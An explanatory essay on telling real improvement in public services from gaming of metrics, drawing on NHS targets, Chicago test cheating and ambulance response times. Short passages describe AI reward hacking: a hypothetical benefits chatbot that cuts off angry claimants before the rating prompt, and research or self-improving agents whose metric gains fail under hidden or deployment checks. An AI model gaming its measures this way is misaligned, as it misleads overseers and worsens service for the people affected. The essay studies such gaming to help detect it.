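# Telling genuine improvement in public services from gaming by checking citizen-facing metrics against independent measures

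## Citizen-facing metrics, gaming, and what counts as an independent measure

Governments judge many public services by citizen-facing metrics, which are figures that citizens see, such as a waiting time, or supply, such as a satisfaction score. Suppose a benefits office's satisfaction score rises from 71 per cent in one quarter to 81 per cent in the next. The office may have hired staff and begun to decide claims in three weeks instead of six. It may have stopped surveying people whose claims it refused, or moved the survey to the end of a friendly phone call, weeks before claimants learn the decision. The rise may also be due to chance in a small sample. Or the office may have both hired staff and stopped surveying refused claimants in the same month.

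Deciding claims faster is a genuine improvement, meaning a change in the service that makes its users better off, whether or not any measure records it. Dropping the refused claimants from the survey is gaming, which means raising a measure in a way that doesn't improve what it stands for. Gaming need not involve lying, since every answer in the trimmed survey may be honest.

An observer cannot distinguish these cases by the score alone and has to compare it with other measures of the same office. Triangulation means judging a claim by comparing measures whose errors have different causes. The satisfaction score is a targeted indicator if someone rewards or judges the office, its staff or its software on it. An untargeted indicator measures the same service, but nobody is rewarded or judged on it. An independent outcome measure records what the service achieved, and the office controls neither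 the data nor the people who collect it. A warning sign is a pattern in the figures that is more likely under gaming than under genuine improvement. Its strength is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the sign is if there is gaming than if there is none.

### Why governments reward these figures

Schuster points out in *Performance, not theatre* that public bodies pursue several social goals at once and have no ready measure like a company's profit or share price. Governments still want to show citizens that services produce value, and they use waiting times and satisfaction scores because these are easy to collect and announce.

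In the United States, *Managing Customer Experience and Improving Service Delivery* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office (OMB), treats customer experience measures as equal in importance to financial and operational ones. Agencies with large or high-stakes public services must survey people after a transaction and submit the results quarterly for publication. One survey item asks whether the interaction increased the respondent's trust in the provider, according to the federal guidance page *Requirements for transforming federal customer experience and service delivery*.

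UK Parliament's *Renewed Women's Health Strategy for England* (2026), a ministerial statement from April, announced a gynaecology trial that will vary what the government pays NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, according to women's feedback on their care. Picker's *Patient Power Payments* (2026), a briefing from a charity that runs patient surveys, cites a literature review that found limited and inconsistent results from paying for patient-reported scores, along with a risk of gaming. The charity also warns that the payments could reward hospitals for how they collect feedback. Even without gaming by hospitals, patients' decisions may not reflect the care they received there. Some may withhold money because they are angry with their family doctor, while others may refuse to take money away from a service that treated them badly.

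Two well-known laws describe how measures can fail when people use them for control or decisions. Goodhart's law, from the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) gives the example of a country where sales of wedding rings predict births. If the government restricts ring sales to slow population growth, couples marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the relationship fails. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) observe in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that people now use the name more widely, for any metric pushed so far that pushing it further is useless or harmful. Campbell's law, named after the American social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the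 stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. This distortion matters a good deal for public services, because the service itself can get worse along with the figure.

### Gaming under the English health targets

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines these pressures in the English health service in the early 2000s. From 2001, the government published an annual rating of zero to three stars for each trust. The rating depended mostly on a small set of key targets, most of them about waiting times. Managers whose trusts missed these targets risked public shame and losing their jobs, while successful trusts earned some freedom from oversight. Bevan and Hood thought this system resembled Soviet industrial planning, and they took three kinds of gaming from the literature on Soviet planning.

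Ratchet effects arise when the centre bases next year's target on this year's result. A manager who expects to stay in post then has a reason to hold this year's result down so that next year's target is easier. A wise Soviet factory director, for example, would beat the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25. A figure used to set targets can therefore understate what a service is able to do.

Threshold effects arise when everyone has the same target. Those below it strain to reach it, those well above it can let their performance slip, and results cluster near it. Individual targets based on past results reduce this clustering but strengthen the ratchet effect, and a uniform target does the reverse.

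Output distortion means meeting a target by neglecting something important that the target doesn't cover. An eye service in Bristol met its waiting-time target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports an estimate that at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

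When a trust announces that it has met its target, Bevan and Hood argue, neither the government nor the public can tell which of four situations lies behind the announcement:

1. All is well, both in the parts of the service that the target covers and in the parts that it does not.
2. The measured part is as good as reported, but unmeasured parts have become unacceptably bad, as in the Bristol eye service.
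3. The figure looks fine and the actions behind it defeat the target's purpose. Under a target that patients should get a family doctor's appointment within two working days, many practices refused to book any further ahead. In one survey 30 per cent of patients said that they could not book three or more working days in advance.
4. The trust missed the target and ambiguous reporting or outright fabrication conceals the miss. The National Audit Office, the public spending auditor, found nine trusts that had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. The causes ran from junior staff following a wrong procedure to what looked like deliberate manipulation.

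The four situations look alike to the centre because it does not know which kind of manager it is dealing with. Some managers volunteer their failures, some report honestly but do not draw attention to them, and some game the targets whenever they have a reason and an opportunity. Targets may also lead some honest managers to start gaming, since they see that honest reporting puts them at a disadvantage.

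In practice, improvement and gaming often occur together. At the end of March 1998, about 67,000 patients in England had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission. Seven years later, the reported number was 24. Between 2001 and 2003, reported waits got worse in Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings. Auditors who made spot checks at 41 English trusts in 2002 found deliberate misreporting at three. This was serious, but cheating on that scale could hardly account for the whole fall, and according to a later round of checks, the errors did not undermine the national trend. In emergency departments, the share of surveyed patients who said they got through within four hours rose from 69 to 77 per cent in two years. That was a real gain, but 77 per cent was still far below the official figure of 96 per cent. Schuster concludes that the star-rated ambulance services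 produced no more value for citizens. Bevan and Hood support the weaker claim that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine.

### The waiting list today

The same uncertainty applies to the falling waiting list for planned treatment in England, which British ministers now cite as evidence of progress. The list counts pathways, one for each referral, so a patient with two conditions can appear twice. A pathway can end because treatment starts, but also because the patient declines it, a clinician decides against it, or the hospital discovers a duplicate. In *NHS*, a written answer on waiting lists, the health minister Karin Smyth (2026) reported that 21.8 million pathways left the list in 2025/26. Hospitals recorded 18.6 million as completed. The other 3.18 million were "unreported removals", a balancing item for departures that the reported flows on and off the list do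 not explain.

Hospitals had a financial reason to close pathways. According to official answers compiled by Stuart Andrew (2026), the opposition health spokesman, the government paid £33 for each pathway closed above an agreed baseline, and spent £32.5 million on this list-checking in 2025/26. The health department has no central count of the pathways that the checking removed.

NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026), however, reports that these removals fell from 17 per cent of all departures before the pandemic to 14 per cent since 2021. Where hospitals gave a reason in 2025, 49 per cent of unreported removals were patients starting treatment, compared with 50 per cent of completed pathways. But only 113,000 records included a reason, and the analysis comes from the organisation whose figures are in dispute. The comparison also weakens ministers' usual reassurance that more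 than 85 per cent of departures are completed pathways, because, on these figures, only about half of completed pathways end in treatment.

Small changes in the number of unreported removals could affect whether the waiting list rises or falls. Nuffield Trust's *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* (2025), from a health policy think tank, counted an average of 244,578 unreported removals a month over two years, while the list fell by only 29,814 between April and May 2025. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2026), the UK's statistics watchdog, concluded that the published figures do not yet clearly distinguish patients who got treatment from those who left the list without it. This evidence does not establish gaming. Deleting a duplicate, for example, makes the list more accurate, although it also makes the list shorter without reducing anyone's wait.

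### Four tests of independence

A second measure helps with such a puzzle only if whatever changed the first measure did not also change the second. Four questions test whether this is the case.

- **Who collects it?** Much of the data behind the star ratings came from the trusts that the ratings judged. Schuster advises governments never to let the body under evaluation be the only source.
- **Who pays the collector?** A collector who needs the measured body's goodwill to win the next contract has a reason to be lenient.
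- **What data does it rest on?** An outsider who works from the body's own records inherits whatever is wrong with them.
- **Does anyone gain a reward from it?** A reward brings Goodhart's law into play. The reward may also reach the supervisor: Soviet ministries cared about the same success indicators as the factories they oversaw, and Bevan and Hood report that they connived at gaming instead of checking it.

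How independent a measure is depends on whose claim it is used to test. The care regulator and NHS England commission Picker to run the national patient surveys. Because no single hospital is Picker's client, the surveys are a fairly independent check on a hospital. They are a less independent check on the claim that the health service as a whole has improved, because NHS England both pays for the surveys and stands to gain from good results. In the American federal survey, OMB supplies the question wording, so agencies can't raise their scores by rewording the questions, but each agency still runs its own survey.

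Applied to the benefits office, the tests give these results:

| Measure | Who collects it | Who pays the collector | What data it rests on | Does anyone gain a reward from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction survey | Usually the office or its contractor | The office | Answers from the claimants it chose to ask and who replied | Often, for a high score |
| Complaint count | The office at first; an ombudsman for cases that go further | The office; public funds for the ombudsman | Claimants' decisions to complain, as the office logs them | Sometimes, for a low count |
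| Appeal result | A tribunal | Public funds outside the office's budget | The office's case file and the claimant's own evidence | Seldom, unless managers set a target for it |
| Unannounced inspection | An inspectorate | Government, or compulsory fees | What inspectors see and hear, plus the office's records | Often, where a rating follows |

None of these measures passes every test. The office's own survey is the weakest. Complaint counts come from citizens, but an office can lower them by hiding the complaint form. The uphold rate, the share of complaints that the investigator finds justified, is more informative, provided that the publisher states whether the share is of complaints received, decided or investigated. Appeal results are the strongest measure because the tribunal is independent of the office. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the tribunal changes,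 but it covers only people with the knowledge and stamina to appeal. An inspection adds new evidence from outside the files, but its rating can also become a target.

A measure can also lose its independence. Patient feedback that nobody acted on was a useful check on a gynaecology department, but once payment depends on that feedback, the department has a reason to influence it.

### The capable optimizer

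How well a check works depends on who is trying to get past it. A capable optimizer is a person, organisation or AI system that is good at raising a measure and has at least one of three abilities.

First, the service knows which checks the overseer runs. English hospitals knew when the government would measure emergency waits, and doctors reported that many hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for that period.

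A service provider may recognise when someone is checking. The most extreme case in Bevan and Hood is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients and who appeared able to stop killing when he had good reason to think he was under suspicion.

Finally, it may be able to influence the check, as any trust can if it supplies the data for its own rating.

Software can also have these abilities. The benefits office might tune a chatbot to raise the rating claimants give at the end of a chat. If the chatbot learns to cut off angry claimants before the rating prompt appears, it is reward hacking, which means raising its measured score without doing the task the score stands for. It has influenced the check by limiting who can answer, and this can happen without anyone at the office intending it.

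Each ability calls for a different defence. Bevan and Hood propose making monitoring more random so that knowledge of the checks is less useful, just as drivers may know where speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on. The Shipman case suggests how much such knowledge matters. A statistical method applied afterwards to old death records would have identified him in 1988, but Bevan and Hood think he would probably have kept his numbers below the threshold had he known it in advance. They want an independent body to audit performance data to guard against influence, and they favour unscheduled visits, partly because staff tell inspectors things. In nursing home inspections in the United States and Australia, a member of staff nearly always gives the inspectors a useful tip. An office that handed most of its casework to software would have fewer staff to give such tips.

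## How comparing two measures separates improvement from gaming

Staff tips and surprise visits let an overseer learn what people in an office did. More often, the overseer has only figures, one that earns the office a reward and perhaps another that doesn't. Simple algebra shows how much the overseer can learn by comparing the two, and what else they need to know first.

### The model and the test

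Let M be the change in a citizen-facing metric over some period, such as the benefits office's rise from 71 to 81 per cent satisfied. Let I be the change in an independent measure over the same period, for example the average mark out of 100 that outside reviewers give to a random sample of the office's decisions. The model is:

M = q + g + e

I = λq + e′

Here q is the rise in M from real improvement alone, and g is the rise from gaming. The noise terms e and e′ represent chance effects, such as which claimants happened to answer the survey. λ (lambda) is how strongly the independent measure responds to real improvement. If λ is 0.5, an improvement that raises satisfaction by 10 points raises the reviewers' marks by 5. The equation for I omits g on the assumption that the office cannot influence the reviewers.

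Nobody can observe q or g directly. But if the overseer multiplies M by λ and subtracts I, q drops out:

λM − I = λg + λe − e′

Without gaming, this gap should differ from zero only by chance. If the two noise terms are independent, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of its chance variation) is √(λ² × SE(M)² + SE(I)²).

Suppose M rises by 10 points with a standard error of 1.5, and I rises by 3 points with a standard error of 2.

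| λ | Rise in I if all of M were real | Gap (λM − I) | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 |

A gap this large is strong evidence of gaming if λ is 1, since chance alone would produce it about once in 400 tries, but almost no evidence if λ is 0.5, since chance would then produce it about once in six. In either case, an overseer still has to combine the gap with other signs through their likelihood ratios.

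The weak result does not rule out gaming by the office. Dividing the gap by λ gives an estimate of g, the part of the rise due to gaming. At λ = 0.5, the estimate is 4 points with a standard error of 4.3, which is consistent with no gaming and with gaming that accounts for the whole rise. For a gap of 2 points to equal two standard errors, the reviewers would need to mark roughly nine times as many cases.

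Every row of the table uses the same observed figures with a different λ. With these figures, the gap exceeds two standard errors only if λ is above about 0.76. Once the results are out, a minister defending the office has a reason to argue for a low λ and a critic for a high one, so somebody needs to set the value beforehand.

### Estimating λ before the target begins

It is natural to estimate λ from a period when nobody was rewarded for scoring well on the metric. Gaming should then be close to zero, and M and I should move together mainly because both respond to real changes in the service.

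The same calculation gives the wrong value for λ once a target is in place. Suppose that λ is 1 and that real improvement varies between offices with a standard deviation of 4 points. Before the target, an analyst who plots I against M for many offices gets a slope of about 0.88, a little below 1 because of the noise in M. After the target, gaming also varies between offices, with the same standard deviation but no relation to real improvement, and the slope falls to about 0.47. An analyst who took 0.47 for λ would be close to the middle row of the table and would find almost no gap, because they would have mistaken the effect of gaming for a weak response in I.

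The fall in the slope is useful evidence. Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A general test for distortions in performance measures*, use it to test for distortion. In their test, a measure is distorted if its association with an organisation's true goal weakens when managers start to reward the measure. Their data from a US job training programme were consistent with distortion, although Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, describe the support as weak.

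A measure that closely tracked the goal before it became a target may therefore stop doing so afterwards. Sloof and van Praag give the example of client satisfaction, which may be a good guide to a salesperson's work until pay depends on it and the salesperson can gain by raising it with discounts or free goods. They also note that the association can weaken without gaming, because an organisation may pick a measure that happened to track the goal unusually well in recent years, and such luck tends not to last. To allow for this, they compared companies that had adopted a profit-based measure for executive pay with similar companies that had not, and still found signs of gaming. A government could make a similar comparison if it introduced a target in some offices before others.

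Data collected only after a target is introduced can even hide a loss completely. Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, imagine a programme with two equal-sized groups of trainees. Before the score counts, staff give group A classroom training, which is worth 100 to each trainee but scores only 20 on the short-run performance measure. They give group B help with job search, which is worth 40 and scores 40. Once the score counts, staff switch group A to job search too, with the same results as for group B. The average score rises from 30 to 40, while the average benefit falls from 70 to 40. An analyst with data only from the later period would see the same scores and benefits in both groups, and could not tell that group A had lost 60 per trainee.

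The table leaves out the error in estimating λ from the earlier period. If the estimate is 1 with a standard error of 0.3, the standard error of the gap grows from 2.5 to about 3.9. The 7-point gap is then less than two standard errors.

### Why the comparison needs causal knowledge

Even data from a period without targets can mislead. Offices in prosperous areas may have both more satisfied claimants and simpler cases that reviewers mark highly, even if the offices did nothing to cause either. The model requires an estimate of how far the independent measure would move if the service improved, which is a question about cause and effect.

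Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish improvement from gaming when people change something about themselves in response to a decision rule. The change is improvement if it raises the outcome that the rule's designer cares about, and gaming if it changes the score but not the outcome. In their example, a software company favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, this is improvement. If contributing has no effect on skill and better engineers just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions are gaming, because they raise applicants' scores but not their skill. The company would see the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

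Miller and colleagues subtract the average outcome before people respond to the rule from the average outcome afterward. A positive result means that the rule encourages improvement, and any other result counts as gaming. This test classifies the rule as a whole. In the two-measure model, a rule passes if q is positive on average, whatever the size of g, so a good deal of gaming can occur under a rule that passes.

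They also prove that nobody can reliably design such rules without causal knowledge. In the proof, one of two variables, A and B, causes the other, but the designer isn't told which. People can freely change A but nothing else, and the designer must find a rule that will improve B or report that none exists. If A causes B, a suitable rule exists and the designer will find it. If B causes A, changing A cannot affect B, so the designer has to report failure. Either answer reveals the direction of causation, which observational data alone generally cannot do. A designer who always answers correctly must therefore have other evidence, such as an experiment. The proof assumes that some feasible change to a cause always improves its effect on average, which is often reasonable but can fail.

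A target can be set on an effect as well as on a cause. Satisfaction is largely an effect of good service, but a satisfaction target can work if serving people better is the easiest way to raise the score. Miller and colleagues construct a mathematical case in which the rule uses only a consequence of the outcome. The outcome still improves, because changing the cause and the consequence together takes less effort than changing the consequence alone. An overseer therefore needs some idea of how much effort gaming takes, as well as of what causes what.

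The multitask theory of the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom predicts that staff shift their effort towards whatever their employer rewards. If the independent measure covers an unrewarded part of the service, it may fall because staff have neglected that part, as happened to follow-up appointments at the Bristol eye service. The gap between the two measures is then evidence that something is wrong, but not that anyone falsified the citizen-facing metric.

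An experiment would probably give a better estimate of λ than passive comparison, because the change in the service would be known. Before any target exists, a government could send extra caseworkers to randomly chosen offices and measure both I and M there and elsewhere. The extra rise in I divided by the extra rise in M would estimate λ.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The test depends on M and I having independent errors. If a run of easy claims raises both satisfaction and the reviewers' marks, the two figures will seem to confirm an improvement even though the service is no better. Shared errors also bias λ, because part of the earlier association between M and I came from those errors rather than from the service.

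*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) offers a partial check for measurement error, using online experiments in which clicks stand in for plays, which are noisier. The paper splits the data from each experiment into two halves and re-estimates the relationship between clicks and plays, taking one measure from each half so that a chance error in one half cannot affect both measures. The result was close to the ordinary estimate, which suggests that measurement error mattered little. An overseer of a benefits office could likewise take satisfaction scores from one random half of the claimants and reviewers' marks from the other. This would not correct for a run of easy claims, which would affect both halves.

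Another problem is that the outcome that matters may come long after the metric is recorded. The job training programme run under the US Job Training Partnership Act is unusually informative because 16 of its more than 600 centres took part in an experiment. Researchers randomly chose which accepted applicants could enter the programme and which would be kept out for 18 months, so they could measure the effect of the training itself. Heckman and colleagues divided the adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age and schooling. They checked whether the groups that did well on short-run measures, such as having a job on leaving, had gained the most from the training.

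The short-run measures were mostly poor predictors of gains. They explained at most about an eighth of the variation in gains between groups, and many of the relationships were negative. Among women, each extra dollar of hourly wage on leaving the programme went with an earnings gain about $578 smaller over 18 months, though this estimate is imprecise. For men, the employment measures did somewhat better. Measuring three months after people left usually weakened the relationship further, and many of the estimated gains changed substantially between 18 and 30 months. For an overseer using early job figures to check the programme's lasting value, λ would have been roughly zero.

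A trainee's wage on leaving depends on their job prospects on arrival, so a centre can raise its figures by enrolling people who would have found work anyway. More generally, any change in who uses a service can move M and I by different amounts. This can create a gap between them when there is no gaming, or close a gap that gaming has caused.

Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, show that the body with the higher reported figure may not be the one gaming more. American health insurers in the Medicare programme report their members' diagnoses, and the government pays more for sicker members. In one of their examples, an insurer with healthy members reports a diagnosis rate of 10 per cent when the true rate is 5, and an insurer with sicker members reports about 14 per cent when the true rate is 12. The first insurer exaggerates more, but the second reports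 the higher rate. Chang and colleagues prove that an analyst cannot work out how willing an insurer is to game without knowing the true rate. The analyst can still rank insurers by their willingness to game by estimating what each would have reported for the same patients.

The ranking method needs records of every patient characteristic that affects both the choice of insurer and the diagnosis, and insurers whose patients overlap in these characteristics. On real Medicare claims, its rankings correlated with how common for-profit providers were, which other researchers suspect of driving false reporting. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because nobody knew which insurers had gamed. The benefits office could do the equivalent by comparing M and I for similar claimants before and after the change, instead of for everyone who applied.

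Averages can also hide a group whose service has got worse. If satisfaction and decision quality both rise by 5 points for the 80 per cent of claimants who apply online, and fall by 10 for the 20 per cent who apply by phone, both averages rise by 2. The two measures agree and there is no gaming, but the service is much worse for one claimant in five.

Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, looked for failures of this sort in 80 simulated experiments, 50 from online advertising and 30 from video recommendation. The best early metrics, such as click rates, moved in the same direction overall as the long-term outcome in at least 97 per cent of experiments. Within particular groups of users, however, the early metric moved in the opposite direction from the overall outcome in 13 per cent of cases for advertising and 68 per cent for video. These percentages probably overstate the problem, because Amudala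 compared each group's early metric with the long-term outcome for everyone, so a group that really did fare differently would count as a failure of the metric. Some reversals would also occur by chance, and Amudala did not correct for the number of groups. Even so, a metric that nearly always matches the overall outcome can be a poor guide to how a particular group is doing.

The most serious failure occurs when gaming also moves I. Then I = λq + μg + e′, where μ is how strongly the independent measure responds to gaming, and the gap, apart from noise, shrinks to (λ − μ)g. If μ equals λ, the gap disappears however much gaming there is. This could happen if an office learned which cases the reviewers would draw and took special care over those, or if coaching taught caseworkers to write decisions in a style that both claimants and reviewers liked.

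Hiding the second measure from the optimizer helps against some kinds of gaming. In *Scientist World* (2026), AI research agents tried to improve on published methods while seeing one metric, and evaluators then scored them on unseen data. When agents refined an existing method, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.57, and a gain on the visible metric became a loss on the hidden data in 8 per cent of runs. When they designed a new method, the figures were 0.69 and 5 per cent. Most gains therefore carried over to new data. But hidden data of the same kind can only reveal gains that depend on the particular examples an agent saw. If the metric itself rewards the wrong thing, an agent that exploits the flaw will score well on both the visible and hidden data.

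Gaming that only wastes staff time is easier to deal with. Centres in the job training programme could choose when to report a trainee's employment status, within 90 days of the end of training. By reporting people with jobs promptly and waiting for the others to find work, they raised the reported employment rate from 47.0 to 58.3 per cent. Heckman and colleagues report that training raised earnings less at centres that did more of this, which suggests that the gaming took up effort that could have gone into teaching. In the model, the lost effort lowers q, which lowers both M and I, so the gap between them still measures the gaming correctly.

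### When the world responds to the change

A change can also pass an honest evaluation and make things worse later, without anyone gaming the measure. Suppose the benefits office tries a shorter claim form. In the trial, decisions are faster and the reviewers find them just as accurate. Once the form is in use everywhere, commercial claims agents learn which answers succeed, applications multiply, and people with genuine claims wait longer. Both measures, M and I, were accurate for the trial, but the trial took place before anyone had adapted to the form.

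Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, study this problem in AI agents that improve themselves. The agent proposes changes to how it acts, and a verifier, a test that takes few resources to run, scores each one. *Improvement fidelity* is the extent to which changes the verifier scores as improvements are still improvements after deployment, once everything around the agent has reacted. One measure of it is the reversal rate, the share of changes with a positive verifier score that turn out to do harm.

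In simulations of Leduc, a simplified form of poker, the reversal rate was 2.5 per cent when opponents had one step to adjust and 51.7 per cent when they had eight. With eight steps, a change that had passed the test was about as likely as not to be harmful. Wang and colleagues also examined a separate set of 90 decisions, drawn from two poker games and a simulated social setting. In 51 of them, none of the options that were best according to the verifier were among the best in deployment.

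A verifier that is accurate overall can still approve harmful changes. Wang and colleagues prove this with a line of policies ranked from worst to best, where the verifier's only mistake is to swap two neighbours. With 100 policies, its ranking still correlates with the true one at above 0.9999. But if the agent always proposes moving from the better of those two neighbours to the worse, every change it makes passes the test and does harm. This matters particularly for a capable optimizer, because a search for higher scores tends to find the places where the measure is wrong. Validating a metric across hundreds of ordinary offices therefore does not validate it for the unusual changes that a determined manager or a piece of software will propose.

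All of these results come from simulations, and public services may adapt more slowly than poker opponents or in different ways. The results still suggest that an overseer should measure I again after claimants, staff and intermediaries have had time to respond, and should not assume that λ from the trial still holds. Because repeated measurement is expensive, Wang and colleagues also tested a rule that directs checks to the options where the result could change the decision. In a driving simulation where only four of eight options could be checked, the average shortfall from the best option was 0.0055 with the rule and 0.0435 when the four were chosen at random. In the simulated social setting, the main comparison was inconclusive.

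## Implausibly fast gains and irregular patterns in the figures

An overseer often has to judge a citizen-facing metric before a second measure is ready. Possible signs of gaming include a rise in the metric that is faster than the service could plausibly have improved, and patterns in the individual records behind it that ordinary work would not produce. Either can also have an innocent explanation.

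### How fast is too fast

The simplest check is to compare a gain with the body's own past changes. Suppose the quarterly change in the benefits office's satisfaction score normally has a standard deviation of 2 points. A rise of 10 points is then five standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be chance. But overseers tend to notice whichever office rose most. Among 200 such offices where nothing had changed, the largest rise would be about 5.5 points through luck alone, and that office's score would probably fall back the next quarter.

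Comparing a body with similar ones helps to rule out causes that affect everyone, such as a mild winter, but the result depends heavily on which bodies are chosen. All four UK countries adopted a target of reaching 75 per cent of ambulance calls that may be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that three English trusts met it in 2000/01 and 26 of 31 did in 2004/05, under the star ratings. Wales and Scotland were still below 60 per cent in 2005/06. A typical English trust's gain therefore looks remarkable compared with Wales but ordinary compared with other English trusts. Bodies under the same pressure may all be gaming, while those under little pressure may not be trying very hard. Auditors in Wales found inflexible shifts and old ambulances that often broke down, so part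 of the gap had real causes.

An overseer can also ask whether the body had the staff and money to produce the gain. For waiting times this can mostly be calculated, because the average wait is roughly the number of pending claims divided by the number decided each week. If the benefits office receives and decides 1,000 claims a week and people wait six weeks, about 6,000 claims are pending. To cut the wait to three weeks, the office has to clear 3,000 claims on top of the new ones. Doing this in a 13-week quarter takes about 230 extra decisions a week, or 23 per cent more output. If the office has 5 per cent more staff on its payroll and nobody can identify a change in how they work, the overseer should ask what happened to the other claims.

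Finally, the overseer should check whether a counting rule changed at about the same time as the gain. English ambulance trusts originally started the clock once staff had taken the details of a call. A 2005 review moved the start to when the call reached the control room, which makes every recorded response time longer even if crews drive as before. The opposite change would look like a sudden improvement. The best remedy is to calculate the figure under both rules for a few months and compare the results.

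### Cheating in Chicago classrooms

The most thorough test of this warning sign comes from schools. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) looked for teachers and administrators who had cheated on the reading and maths tests in Chicago's public schools, for example by correcting pupils' answer sheets. They had every answer given by pupils in grades 3 to 7 from 1993 to 2000, covering more than 40,000 classroom-years. The stakes rose in 1996, when the city began putting schools with low reading scores on probation and holding back low-scoring pupils in some grades.

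Their method combines two indicators. The first looks for a jump that later vanishes, since pupils don't keep knowledge they never had. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 among all classes in the same grade, subject and year, and calculated:

SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of the same pupils' gain next year)²

A class at the 95th percentile one year whose pupils are at the 10th percentile the next gets 1.71 out of a possible 2. If the pupils stay at the 95th percentile, the class gets only 0.91.

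The second indicator combines four measures of how odd the answers are:

- how unlikely the most surprising block of identical answers in the class is, given the pupils' past scores and backgrounds
- how similar the pupils' answers are across the whole test
- whether that similarity is concentrated in a few questions
- whether pupils miss easy questions and get hard ones right

Neither indicator proves much alone. Over most of the range, classes with odder answers were hardly more likely to have a jump that vanished, but the likelihood rose steeply among the classes with the oddest answers. About one class in 90 was in the top 5 per cent on both indicators, compared with about one in 400 if the two were unrelated.

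Jacob and Levitt estimated how many honest classes would be extreme on both measures by looking at classes that were only slightly unusual, where cheating should be rare. The number of extreme classes above that estimate implied cheating on at least one test in 3.4 to 5.6 per cent of classrooms a year, depending on the cut-offs. This assumes that honest classes at the extreme behave like those nearer the middle, which nobody can check directly. Reassuringly, the method found no cheating when they shuffled real pupils into imaginary classes.

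They also altered answer sheets themselves to see what the method would detect. In the table, a crude cheat corrects the same run of questions for each chosen pupil, while a careful one corrects questions at random. The honest teacher produces an equally large gain, but the pupils improve mostly on the easier questions and keep some of the gain.

| Answers changed | Crude cheating flagged | Careful cheating flagged | Honest teacher flagged |
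|---|---|---|---|
| 3 questions for a quarter of the class | Under 4% | Under 2% | About 1%, as for any class |
| 6 questions for half the class | Over 50% | Over 33% | Under 3% |
| 9 questions for the whole class | About 90% | About 90% | Nearly 40% |

The likelihood ratio for crude cheating is above 16 in the middle row but only a little over 2 in the bottom row. The largest gains are therefore the easiest to flag, but flagging them is least useful for distinguishing cheating from exceptional teaching. Gains of that size occur in about one classroom in 1,000, and most small-scale cheating goes undetected.

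In spring 2002 the school system let the two economists test the method on real classes. Specially trained staff retested 117 classrooms three to four weeks after the original test, using a different version and guarding the answer sheets (Jacob and Levitt 2002, *Catching Cheating Teachers*). The selection relied on that year's gains and answer patterns because the following year's scores did not exist yet. It also included two comparison groups, one with large gains but ordinary answer patterns and one picked at random.

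On the reading test, classes with both large gains and suspicious answers lost 16.2 points, slightly more than a typical year's gain. Classes with large gains but ordinary answers improved slightly, and the random group, for which reading and maths results were pooled, lost 2.3 points. Lower effort on a test that didn't count can therefore explain only a small part of the suspected classes' fall.

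In maths, the size of a class's gain revealed little about whether it was genuine. The suspected classes and the large-gain comparison classes had improved by about the same amount on the original test. On the retest, the suspected classes lost more than 10 points and the comparison classes lost 3.3. An overseer who retested classes based only on the size of their gains, as Chicago had done in the preceding years, would have spent much of the budget retesting the classes of good teachers.

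That overseer would also have missed some of the cheating. Another 21 classes had suspicious answers but no unusual gain, and they lost 8.8 points in reading. Cheating seems to have made a bad year look average in these classes.

### Bunching and rounding near a target

Public services seldom have data as detailed as a pupil's answer sheet, but many record a time for every case. If a target sets a threshold, those times can help detect gaming. Without gaming, the number of ambulance responses should fall gradually after the peak, with no sudden drop at the eight-minute target.

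England's health inspectorate, the Commission for Health Improvement, found that one ambulance service had "corrected" response times from just over eight minutes to just under. It then looked at the other services and found the same practice in about a third of trusts. In some, the number of responses dropped abruptly after eight minutes, and one had a large spike at exactly eight minutes.

The analysts tested whether a drop was too sharp to be chance by fitting a line to the counts between 7:01 and 8:00 and using it to predict the number of calls between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the cases they judged significant, the actual number was outside the 95 per cent prediction interval. This method is reasonable for detecting a break, but it measures the size of the break poorly because any calls that staff had moved would already be in the minute before the target and would inflate the prediction.

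One trust's recorded times spiked at every whole minute because staff entered many of the times by hand and rounded them. This rounding is careless but doesn't favour the target. The warning sign is an excess of times at the target threshold that doesn't appear at other round numbers.

Bevan and Hamblin report the inspectorate's estimate that corrections improved a trust's performance by at most 6 per cent, while trusts had gained up to 20 per cent since 1999. On that evidence, most of the gain at the fastest-improving trusts did not come from altering recorded times near the threshold.

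Other kinds of gaming don't show up in the distribution of response times, and the 6 per cent estimate does not include them. If a control room starts the clock 30 seconds late on every call, every response looks 30 seconds faster and the distribution stays smooth. In 2006, an audit found that six of the 31 English trusts had recorded response times inaccurately. Some had started the clock late, and some had changed a call's urgency afterwards to suit the time achieved. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening also varied fivefold between trusts, although the inspectorate found hard evidence of deliberate reclassification only once.

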